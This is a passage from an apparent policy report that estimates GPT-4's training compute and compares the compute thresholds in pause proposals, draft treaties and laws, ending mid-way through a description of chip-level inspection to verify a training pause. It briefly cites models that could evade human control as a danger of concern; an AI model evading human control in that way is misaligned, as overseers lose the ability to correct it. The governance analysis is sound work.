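In March 2023, Kucharavy and colleagues tried to estimate GPT-4's size from the only information OpenAI had published about its compute, a graph of loss against compute, with compute shown as a fraction of GPT-4's. They matched the loss to an older scaling law for text. If GPT-4 was dense, with every token using every parameter, the match implied about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. They did not convert this into compute, but the formula gives 2.9 x 10^27 FLOP, well over a hundred times the Epoch estimate.

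Kucharavy and colleagues themselves rejected the reading of GPT-4 as a dense model. It required about 20 times as much training data as the largest dataset any developer had reported, and they could not see where OpenAI would have found it. They suggested a mixture-of-experts model instead, with around 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. Even if all the parameters were active, training would have taken only 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP.

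The hardware formula rules out the dense reading more decisively. At 36% utilization, 25,000 A100s would need about 32 years to perform 2.9 x 10^27 FLOP. The error probably comes from Kucharavy and colleagues' stated assumption that losses on code and on ordinary text are comparable. OpenAI had measured the loss on its own code. Code is usually easier to predict than prose, so a low loss on code can make a model look far larger than it is.

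### The Epoch estimate and FLI's chart

*Policymaking in the Pause*, the Future of Life Institute's policy brief of April 2023, includes a chart of the compute used to train well-known models. The brief came out three months before the SemiAnalysis leak, and it credits its estimate for GPT-4 to Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch. According to the chart's caption, OpenAI used approximately 7,000% more compute for GPT-4 than for GPT-3, and 700% more than Google used for Minerva, the next largest model.

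An increase of 7,000% comes on top of the original 100%, so GPT-4 took 71 times as much compute as GPT-3:

71 x 3.14 x 10^23 ≈ 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP

By the same logic, 700% more than Minerva means eight times as much, which puts Minerva at about 2.8 x 10^24 FLOP. That is plausible because Google made Minerva by training its PaLM model further, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 2.5 x 10^24 FLOP for PaLM.

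FLI acknowledged in the caption that OpenAI had released no official details, but it gave no margin of error. It used the comparison to show how far GPT-4 was ahead of earlier models and did not propose the figure as a limit on training.

Cottier's estimate used the hardware method. Epoch AI lists the current version as 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP and says it could roughly estimate the hardware and the duration from "secondhand reporting". The number of chips can be inferred from Cottier and colleagues, who put the purchase price of GPT-4's training hardware at $800 million. They price an A100 at $15,000, then multiply by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, which gives about $30,600 per chip. Dividing $800 million by that gives roughly 26,000 chips, so they probably assumed about 25,000.

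Cottier's original estimate can't have been copied from the leak, because the brief came out first. That makes Epoch's figure the best evidence that the SemiAnalysis total is about right. But 25,000 chips had been a popular guess since March, and that guess may have influenced both estimates.

Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision" in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. In its guide to methods, it uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, meaning one with a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in each direction. For GPT-4, that would be from about 7 x 10^23 to 6.5 x 10^26 FLOP.

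Both ends of that range are hard to believe. The low end is about a quarter of PaLM's compute, and GPT-4 easily beat PaLM on OpenAI's published benchmarks. To reach the high end at 36% utilization, OpenAI would have needed about 80,000 A100s running continuously from the chip's release in May 2020 until GPT-4 was finished in August 2022. Epoch gives each model a single label based on its most uncertain entry (compute, parameters or dataset size), so the label may overstate the uncertainty about compute.

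Epoch's researchers also used a narrower range for GPT-4's training, 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, in a simulation reported by The Decoder. Cottier and colleagues considered their estimates of chip-hours accurate to within a factor of three. For GPT-4, that would mean about 7 x 10^24 to 6 x 10^25 FLOP if the assumed chip type and utilization were right.

A competitor's statement offers a small further check. Inflection said that it had trained its Inflection-2.5 model with "40% of the compute of GPT-4". It had reported 10^25 FLOP for the previous version, Inflection-2, and Epoch assumes that the newer model took at least as much because it did better on many tests. If Inflection-2.5 took 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 took 2.5 x 10^25. But Inflection may have based its 40% figure on a published estimate of GPT-4's compute rather than on inside knowledge.

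### Nvidia's keynote and later disclosures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a similar calculation at the company's conference in March 2024. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reported his estimate that training a model with trillions of parameters on trillions of tokens would take "30 billion quadrillion" operations. That is 3 x 10^25 FLOP, or about 1,000 years of work for a single chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s. AIwire (2024) reported that Huang was talking about GPT-4, which it said had about 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on "several trillion" tokens.

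The keynote supports the order of magnitude but not much more. Huang may well have known how OpenAI used Nvidia's chips, but the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters had been public for eight months, and the keynote was a sales presentation with round numbers. The total of 3 x 10^25 is also what the formula gives for 1.8 trillion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens if every parameter is active. Huang's staff could have calculated it that way, in which case they used too many active parameters and too few tokens, and came close to the SemiAnalysis total partly by luck.

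Later writers have mostly repeated the existing figures. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper on data-centre design, notes that GPT-4's parameters "are not officially disclosed" but uses the familiar figures of 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) still relies on Epoch's own estimate. Neither paper includes new information from OpenAI, and there is no sign that the company had released a total by late 2026.

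OpenAI has disclosed just as little about some later models. To estimate the cost of training GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had to assume a range of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

### What the total leaves out

All of these estimates cover the training run that produced GPT-4. They exclude the experiments and failed attempts before it and most of the fine-tuning after it.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, the median would put the total at about 4.6 x 10^25 FLOP and the upper end at 8.4 x 10^25. Cottier and colleagues had no direct information about GPT-4's development and based their range on other models. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 together took about 14% as much compute as the largest one, even without counting failures. The developers of BLOOM,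 an openly published model, used about 63% of their compute on smaller versions. Meta's developers estimated that the full cost of OPT-175B was roughly twice that of its largest training run.

The small models that OpenAI trained to predict GPT-4's performance each used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so even a hundred of them would have added no more than 10%. Large experiments and abandoned runs could have added far more, but OpenAI has published nothing about them.

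The restarts in the leaked summary make the total depend on which computation is counted. When a cluster fails, engineers go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since then. The chips performed the lost arithmetic, but it contributed nothing to the finished model. The parameter formula leaves it out, and so does a utilization figure that counts only useful work. A regulator who took the total from the chips' records would therefore get a higher number than one who calculated it from the number of parameters and tokens.

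According to the leaked summary, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 2 trillion more tokens after the main run so that it could handle images. If this training used all 280 billion active parameters, it added about 3.4 x 10^24 FLOP, or 16% of the main run's total. The summary also mentions millions of examples of instructions and answers, but even 10 million examples of 1,000 tokens each would add less than 0.1%. Epoch records fine-tuning separately from the main total.

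Including experiments in training compute, rather than only the final run, can change which of two models counts as larger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* compares only the final runs, but adds that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

A limit at GPT-4's level would have to count compute the same way for GPT-4 and for the models it restricts. If a regulator set the limit at the compute used in GPT-4's final training run but counted all the compute used to develop a new model, a laboratory that repeated OpenAI's work exactly would use about twice the limit.

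### What counts as one FLOP

The unit, FLOP, is also unclear, because AI chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, which are less precise. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit whole numbers. *Report on Frontier Model Training* says that the fastest formats for AI are up to 30 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the best chips, and it calls FLOP an "ill-defined" measure for this reason.

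An analyst using the hardware method has to know which number format the developer used, because using the peak speed for the wrong format can double or halve the estimate. Patel and Nishball specify a 16-bit format for GPT-4. The parameter method avoids this problem because the number of multiplications and additions doesn't depend on how many bits each number has.

The same number of FLOP can take quite different amounts of machine time, depending on the precision of the numbers used. Patel and Nishball give 100,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips a combined peak of 99 x 10^18 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 198 x 10^18 with 8-bit ones. Developers reach about 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers and 35% with 8-bit ones. A company that switched to 8-bit numbers could therefore perform 2 x 10^25 FLOP in a little over half the time, yet both runs would count equally under a limit set in FLOP alone.

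Epoch AI makes no adjustment for the format, but it does adjust for how developers count operations. Many chips carry out a multiplication and an addition as one combined instruction, which some developers report as a single operation. Epoch counts it as two, to match the way manufacturers quote chip speeds. If Epoch counted it as one, its estimate for GPT-4 would fall to about 10^25 operations.

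### Low, central and high cases

The table gives three sets of inputs for GPT-4's final training run, all using the A100's 16-bit peak speed of 3.12 x 10^14 FLOP/s.

| Case | Chips | Days | Utilization | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 100 | 35% | 0.9 x 10^25 |
| Central | 25,000 | 95 | 33% | 2.1 x 10^25 |
| High | 25,000 | 180 | 50% | 6.1 x 10^25 |

The central case follows the SemiAnalysis figures and matches Epoch's estimate. The low case assumes a much smaller cluster. In 2020, Microsoft announced a 10,000-chip machine for OpenAI, and some outsiders believed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about that many A100s. But they usually assumed a run of around six months, which would bring the total back to about 2 x 10^25 FLOP. The high case combines the longer schedule from the forum discussion with the top of the normal range for utilization. 25,000 chips would have had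 to run at 50% utilization for almost ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the upper end of the range Epoch's researchers used, and no report suggests that they did.

The central case is much more likely than the low or high case. It fits the reporting on the model's design, the hardware and OpenAI's budget, though the reports on design and hardware may not be independent. Still, the high case is more than six times the low one, and a laboratory that wanted to stay below GPT-4's compute could not have known where in that range the limit lay.

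## Which limits did proposals and laws set?

Epoch estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP, but none of the main proposals or laws uses that number as its limit. Their drafters chose powers of ten, from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. The most common choices are 10^25, which is about half of Epoch's estimate, and 10^26, which is nearly five times the estimate.

### Turning the estimate into a number

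A government that wanted to enforce the pause letter in 2023 could have set the limit at the estimate of GPT-4's training compute. This would have matched the letter's wording most closely, but OpenAI could have made the limit look wrong at any time by publishing the real figure. The government could have ordered OpenAI to disclose the figure in confidence, but announcing a limit based on it would have revealed the figure to OpenAI's competitors.

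Rounding the limit to a power of ten makes the uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute matter much less. Plausible inputs put GPT-4 between about 0.9 x 10^25 and 6.1 x 10^25 FLOP. All of that range is below 10^26 and nearly all of it is above 10^25, so a regulator can be fairly sure that GPT-4 falls between the two. The direction of rounding still matters a lot, because a ban above 10^25 would prevent a laboratory from repeating GPT-4's training run, while a ban above 10^26 would allow a run with almost five times as much compute as GPT-4's.

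Setting the limit above GPT-4's training compute also leaves room for differences in how compute is counted, such as whether a regulator includes experiments. In 2023 several companies were trying to match GPT-4, so if the limit had been exactly at its level, the legality of their training runs would have depended on the counting method.

The safety argument for a limit below GPT-4 is that, if nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, a limit well below the frontier leaves room for error. But such a limit also rules out models of a kind that people already use without disaster.

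Several proposals combine two limits. Developers must register training runs above the lower limit or accept monitoring, and they may not carry out runs above the higher one.

### PauseAI's three conditions

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) kept the letter's comparison with GPT-4 and attached numbers to it. It wanted a treaty between all members of the United Nations that would permit general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety could be guaranteed. In the version of the proposal dated 9 October 2024, a system counted as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any one of three conditions:

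- It had more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters.
- Its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.
- Its capabilities were "expected to exceed GPT-4".

Under the first two conditions, GPT-4 itself counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". It reportedly has about 1.8 trillion parameters, and OpenAI probably trained it with about twice the permitted compute. The conditions would have made little difference to OpenAI, which had no reason to train the same model again, but a competitor could not have caught up by training a model of the same size with the same compute.

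The third condition again has the problem that a developer must forecast what a model will be able to do before training it. This matters less here because the other two conditions apply regardless of the forecast. Only the third condition would cover a developer who used a much better method to train a model that beat GPT-4 while staying below both numbers.

PauseAI also wanted an international agency to approve every new training run above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, so this rule would have applied to far more developers than the group's limit at GPT-4's level.

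Four months later, PauseAI (2025) removed GPT-4's name in a new version dated 4 February 2025. This version called for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" and kept the limits on parameters and FLOP, but its third condition was now an expected score above 86% on the multiple-choice test MMLU instead of a comparison with GPT-4. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, so the group had apparently rounded that result down. A published score gives a laboratory a definite limit to stay below, but it also reduces "more powerful" to performance on one test.

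The February version also uses the three conditions to define "general" AI, so a chatbot that can discuss almost any subject does not count as general if it is small enough and does badly enough on MMLU. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* explains that the group wanted to exempt narrow systems such as medical image classifiers, but that a ban would give developers "strong incentives to stretch the definition" of narrow AI. The group therefore left "narrow" undefined and relied on the three conditions.

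### Aguirre's registry and cap

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, proposed a cap on training compute in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He put GPT-4's training compute at about 10^25 FLOP, citing Epoch's estimate of 2 x 10^25 and the leaked figures. He wrote that this number "may signify the threshold between human-competitive and super-human capability".

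In the October 2023 forum exchange, Aguirre had said that FLI's call for a pause did not rest on any particular capability. The essay gives GPT-4's compute more significance than that statement did, but qualifies the claim with "may". Later in the essay, Aguirre conceded that nobody knows how far AI can advance before people lose control of it, and that the danger point might be one or two generations away. His main reason for stopping at the present level was that the race would only become harder to interrupt.

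Aguirre's plan left the cap unspecified, calling it N, and required developers to register any training run above N/100. The United States would first set up the registry and ask companies not to train above N. An international agency would later make the cap binding, and could lower it if methods improved or raise it if developers could guarantee safety.

Two years later, the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which accompany a longer essay by Aguirre, gave numbers. Their example includes a cap of 10^27 FLOP and a registry for runs above 10^25 FLOP, so the ratio is still 100 to 1. The cap is about 48 times the Epoch estimate for GPT-4. The example also limits the speed at which anyone may run a model to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

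Aguirre presented 10^27 as an example and did not derive it from a measured danger. By 2025 developers had trained models well beyond GPT-4's compute, so a ban at 10^25 would have required them to use less compute than they already were. Aguirre's *Appendixes* also sort AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and list GPT-4 as strong only in generality. That puts it in the second-lowest of five risk tiers, where developers need no permission before training.

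Aguirre also specified that a model's total includes data preparation and fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, the larger model's training compute counts too. Without this rule, a company could train a model above the cap in a place where the cap did not apply, then sell a small copy that was legal everywhere. Trials that people looked at and discarded do not count, so the total is closer to the Epoch estimate for GPT-4 than to the compute used in OpenAI's whole development programme.

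### Limits below the frontier

The lowest limits come from proposals to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI better than humans at most or all intellectual tasks. A draft treaty from 2023 would have banned systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and required safeguards for those above 10^21. It would also have banned human-level AI regardless of the compute used. The parties would have met at least once a year to review the upper limit, because the drafters expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time.

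A limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute and less than half of what Google used for PaLM in 2022. The draft covered possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, so it would have taken GPT-4 off the market. FLI had said the pause would not do this.

The drafters defined a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 mostly with 16-bit numbers, so a literal reading would exclude most of that computation. The drafters probably wanted a standard unit, but a treaty would have to state how to convert other formats into it.

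The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superhuman AI, chose the same upper limit two years later. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Unlike the 2023 draft, the agreement is meant to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe. Under *Article IV*, as published by If Anyone Builds It, exceptions may allow larger runs supervised by the body that oversees the agreement.

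MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP although its researchers wrote that even the frontier models of 2025, which were trained with far more compute, were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. They noted that the limit would be a little below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 x 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 x 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

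The researchers chose such a low limit mainly because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Scaling laws could not predict this while methods and data were improving so quickly. The researchers compared the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. They also thought existing models might be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research without human help.

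The researchers expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. By then, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took between 3 x 10^24 and 9 x 10^24 in 2025. A model at the limit could therefore be about as capable as DeepSeek-R1 or better, which is closer to the frontier than it appears from the raw compute figures.

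One reason to set the limit higher was that inspectors can find 100,000 chips much more easily than 1,000. MIRI gave this less weight. It calculated that someone with 16 H100 chips, the smallest cluster the agreement would monitor, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP if the chips always ran at peak speed. At a more realistic utilization of 40%, the run would take five years. The lower limit of 10^22 is meant to be high enough that hobbyists do not cross it by accident.

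The researchers called the limit a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data available when the agreement took effect. They were also betting that later secret research would not lower the compute needed to 10^22 FLOP. One reader replied that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough. If so, no compute limit could be enforced in practice, and the reader thought a plan should not depend on enforcing one.

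Uncertainty about where the danger begins supports a low limit, but it also counts against any particular number, since it gives no reason to think that 10^24 FLOP is safe and 10^25 is not. MIRI partly accepted this, writing that it was not tied to these limits and that negotiators should be able to change them. In 2023 FLI wanted to hold the frontier where it was, whereas MIRI would have accepted models beyond the frontier if anyone could show that they were well short of superintelligence. It recommended staying below the frontier only because nobody could.

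### The White House keeps the comparison

In July 2023, four months after the letter, several AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments that used nearly the same comparison as FLI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of what such models had to surpass, but gave no FLOP figure or test score.

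For new models above that limit, the companies promised to have insiders and outside experts look for dangerous abilities before release, and to publish the results and the models' limitations. They also promised to protect unreleased parameters from theft and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses.

If a model beat GPT-4 at some tasks and lost at others, someone had to judge whether it was more powerful "overall", and in practice that was the company itself. This was tolerable because a company that wrongly classed its model as more powerful would only do some extra testing. Under a ban, the same vague wording would determine whether the model was allowed to exist.

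It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant the date of release, the first company to release a better model would have to test it, but a competitor that matched it a month later would not. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments left out any system only as capable as GPT-4, and was concerned that less capable and narrower systems also needed rules. The omission mattered most for companies still catching up with OpenAI, which could release a model equal to GPT-4 without any of the promised tests.

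### The EU's 10^25

The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act has the clearest link to GPT-4 of any in law, though the article that sets it does not name GPT-4 or any other model. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission explained its choice of the 10^25 threshold in a set of questions and answers in December 2023, shortly after negotiators had agreed on the Act. The Flemish government's business agency published a copy as VLAIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Commission said the threshold "captures the currently most advanced GPAI [general-purpose AI] models, namely OpenAI's GPT-4" and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. It added that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough, so it was reasonable to place extra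 duties on their developers.

Officials were more guarded at a press conference around the same time. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, they agreed that the threshold was meant to include important generative models, but said that the rules "were not written with certain companies in mind" and that developers were best placed to judge whether their models qualified. The two accounts are compatible, because the Commission could choose a threshold with GPT-4 in mind and still leave OpenAI to confirm the model's training compute, which only OpenAI knew.

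The written answer is good evidence that the Commission wanted GPT-4 to be above the threshold. It does not show how negotiators arrived at 10^25 or whether they considered other numbers. If they wanted to be confident of including GPT-4, 10^25 was the natural choice, because 10^26 would have excluded it. The lowest plausible estimate of GPT-4's training compute is just under 10^25, but even then the Commission could have included it, because it can designate models below the threshold on grounds such as test results or the number of users.

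Crossing the threshold does not stop a training run. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that the model will reach it. It must then evaluate the model, reduce any "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm, such as making biological weapons easier to develop), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market.

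The Commission describes the threshold as a way to single out the most advanced models "at any given point in time". The number should therefore rise as models advance, and the Commission has the power to change it. It was chosen to include GPT-4 and perhaps one other model, but in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed it. The threshold was becoming a general rule for large developers. Experts and national governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

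### The American 10^26

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set a limit ten times as high, at 10^26 operations. Developers who trained models with more than that had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the limit was 10^23 operations. The order also covered large computing clusters, which bear on verification. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

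The order does not mention GPT-4 or explain why the limit was 10^26. It set the limit as a stopgap until the Department of Commerce worked out better technical conditions. It defines the models of concern by the danger they pose, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. The much lower limit for models trained on biological data fits that purpose, since a specialised model could be dangerous with far less training compute than a chatbot.

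Even so, 10^26 is above every plausible estimate of GPT-4's compute, so the reporting duty began with the next generation of models. This would have been a sensible way to monitor frontier models without asking companies to report on those they had already released, but nothing in the order shows that its drafters chose the number for this reason.

State legislators then adopted the federal figure. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions before and after training. Early drafts applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "similar performance" clause also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

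Suppose a developer in 2026 had a method four times as efficient as those of 2024. A model trained with 3 x 10^25 FLOP would then perform like a 2024 model trained with 1.2 x 10^26. The clause would cover the newer model even though its compute was less than a third of the limit. As methods improved, the bill would have applied to smaller and smaller training runs without any change to the number in the text.

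The clause had the same weakness as "more powerful than GPT-4", and the comparison it required was harder to make. OpenAI had published GPT-4's test results, but when Wiener introduced the bill, no developer had announced a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so nobody could look up how such a model performed. A developer had to compare its planned model with a hypothetical one before training, because some of the duties began then. A small company with an efficient method might not have known whether the law applied to it.

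Later amendments replaced the "similar performance" clause with a requirement that a model use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At MIRI's rate of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million, so at 2025 prices the two thresholds described roughly the same training run. As chips improved, the same compute would have become cheaper, so the cost threshold would have exempted more developers over time, whereas the "similar performance" clause would have covered more.

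According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the final bill would also have counted an existing large model as a new model if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 x 10^25 operations. That is about 1.4 times the estimated compute of GPT-4's main training run, so few companies would have reached it by fine-tuning alone. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

California enacted a milder law, Senate Bill 53, in 2025. It also sets its limit at 10^26 operations, and it counts fine-tuning after the main run. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same limit. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither law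 names GPT-4 as a reference point.

A reader of MIRI's proposal suggested that lawmakers had set their thresholds by "political feasibility rather than safety analysis", and a MIRI researcher agreed. The public documents mostly support this. The Commission justified 10^25 by pointing to the models it would include, and the American drafters did not publish a justification for 10^26. But these thresholds only determine who has to test and report, so a lawmaker can choose one without knowing how much compute makes a model dangerous, as long as it is low enough to include the models most worth examining.

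### The limits compared

The table divides each limit by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. That estimate covers only the main training run, so the multiples are slightly too high for laws that also count fine-tuning.

| Proposal or law | Limit in FLOP | Multiple of the Epoch estimate | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft treaty, lower limit | 10^21 | 0.00005 | Safeguards |
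| MIRI, lower limit | 10^22 | 0.0005 | Monitoring |
| US executive order, biological data (revoked) | 10^23 | 0.005 | Reporting |
| 2023 draft treaty, upper limit | 10^24 | 0.05 | Ban |
| MIRI, upper limit | 10^24 | 0.05 | Ban, with possible exceptions |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | 0.5 | Ban unless safety can be guaranteed |
| Aguirre, 2025, lower limit | 10^25 | 0.5 | Registration |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 0.5 | Notification, risk assessment and incident reports |
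| US executive order, other models (revoked) | 10^26 | 4.8 | Reporting |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | 4.8 | Safety precautions, if training also cost over $100 million |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 4.8 | Incident reports, and published safety frameworks for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 4.8 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports for large developers |
| Aguirre, 2025, upper limit | 10^27 | 48 | Ban |

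All the bans are proposals, and the limits in law only trigger duties such as testing and reporting. The proposed bans range from a twentieth of GPT-4's compute to 48 times as much, a factor of about 1,000. They differ because their proponents disagree about how much risk to accept and because they were proposed at different times. A cap at GPT-4's level would have stopped growth in training compute in 2023, but by 2025 it would have required a return to less compute than developers were already using. Errors in the estimate of GPT-4's compute are too small to explain the range.

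The limits in the laws are much closer together, but the difference between the EU's 10^25 FLOP and the American 10^26 still had practical effects. A company that repeated GPT-4's training run would have extra duties in the EU but not under the American limits. The Commission estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, and many more companies can afford that than ten times as much.

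### Calls without GPT-4

By 2025, FLI had stopped using GPT-4 as a marker in its main public appeal. That October, it published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and under control, and strong public support for doing so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that 50,000 people had signed, including leading AI scientists.

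The statement used a capability criterion instead of a comparison with an existing model, and it dropped the time limit. This avoided the question of whether a model was slightly better than GPT-4, and the statement could not go out of date when companies released stronger models. But a regulator could not apply the criterion to a training run. Companies could keep scaling up their models and claim that each one fell short of superintelligence, and nobody could prove them wrong before training ended.

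MIRI's draft agreement, published the following month, also prohibits superintelligence, but it turns that aim into a rule by setting a numerical limit that inspectors can check. The limit is so low that it rules out models weaker than those already on sale. FLI's statement could attract wide support partly because it did not specify a limit.

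## Could a pause at GPT-4's level have been verified?

In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for tracking "large pools of computational capability" and for a pause that outsiders could verify. To track these pools, a government has to know where the large clusters are and who owns them, and to verify a pause it must also know what the owners are running on them. In 2023, governments could probably have located most of the large clusters through ordinary business records and site visits. Nobody had built technical tools for checking what ran on the clusters, but inspectors with good access to a cooperative company could have ruled out a training run of GPT-4's size.

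A busy cluster would not have been a sign of cheating, because FLI's terms allowed laboratories to go on selling GPT-4 and training smaller models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a Harvard paper from the same month as the letter, points out that training for a harmful purpose takes the same hardware as training for a useful one. Under a limit on compute, forbidden and permitted training can be even more alike, because a forbidden run may use the same chips, code and data as a permitted one and differ only in going on for longer.

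### The smallest cluster that could repeat GPT-4's training

FLI did not say how many chips made a pool "large". For a pause, the number that matters is the smallest cluster that could perform as much computation as GPT-4's training run before the pause ended. The hardware formula gives it when rearranged:

number of chips = training compute / (peak speed per chip x utilization x training time in seconds)

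With the Epoch estimate of 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP, Nvidia's A100 chips, 35% utilization and six months (about 1.58 x 10^7 seconds), this comes to:

2.1 x 10^25 / (3.12 x 10^14 x 0.35 x 1.58 x 10^7) ≈ 12,200 chips

OpenAI reportedly used about twice as many chips because it finished in 90 to 100 days. A developer with more time or faster chips needs fewer of them. Shavit puts the peak speed of the H100, the A100's successor, at about 10^15 FLOP/s.

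| Length of training run | A100s needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24,400 | 7,600 |
| 6 months | 12,200 | 3,800 |
| 1 year | 6,100 | 1,900 |
| 2 years | 3,000 | 950 |

The size of a cluster worth tracking therefore depends on how long the pause lasts. If the pause had lasted two years, a government would have had to watch even clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s. The size also depends on GPT-4's training compute, which is uncertain. The low and high cases, 0.9 x 10^25 and 6.1 x 10^25 FLOP, correspond to about 5,200 and 35,000 A100s running for six months.

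A regulator could avoid recalculating the threshold for every new chip by setting it in FLOP/s. The chips in each six-month cluster in the table have a combined peak speed of about 3.8 x 10^18 FLOP/s.

It would have been difficult to assemble a cluster of 12,200 A100s in 2023 without suppliers noticing. It would have cost around $370 million, based on the price of about $30,600 per installed A100 implied by Cottier and colleagues' figures. Shavit's figures imply that the world had fewer than 2 million AI chips in 2022, enough for at most about 160 clusters of this size even if all the chips had been A100s in suitable clusters. Sastry and colleagues add that such clusters sit in large data centres that draw a lot of power.

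### The policy brief's recommendations

In its April 2023 policy brief, the Future of Life Institute recommended that governments let a developer use large amounts of specialized compute only after it completed a comprehensive risk assessment. The assessment would have to include a detailed plan for reducing risks to individuals, communities and society. The proposal was closer to a permanent licensing system than to a pause, since a developer with a satisfactory assessment could go ahead.

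To make the system work, FLI wanted governments to monitor how data centres in their territory used compute. It also wanted cloud providers and companies that sell high-performance computing parts in large volumes to carry out "know-your-customer" checks, as banks do. The United States had required licences to export many of these parts since 2022, but only to certain destinations. The licences therefore did not show who was building large clusters inside the country, and companies in the restricted destinations had avoided them by renting chips from cloud providers.

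Customer checks would have been a good way to find large users of cloud providers, which already bill by the chip-hour. But a chip seller knows much less about how its chips are used after delivery, and a company that runs its own data centres has no cloud provider to report on it.

For those companies, FLI proposed that chip firmware (the basic software built into a chip) should "alert regulators to unauthorized large training runs", citing Shavit's paper. Shavit had proposed something slower and more laborious than an alert.

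### Shavit's inspection scheme

A single chip in a large cluster holds only a fragment of the model, so its firmware cannot tell how big the whole training run is or whether anyone has authorised it. Shavit's solution was to have each chip keep evidence that inspectors could interpret later:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model parameters in its memory. It then calculates a hash of the copy, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the copy can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the parameters. The chip stores the hash, and the owner keeps the copy.
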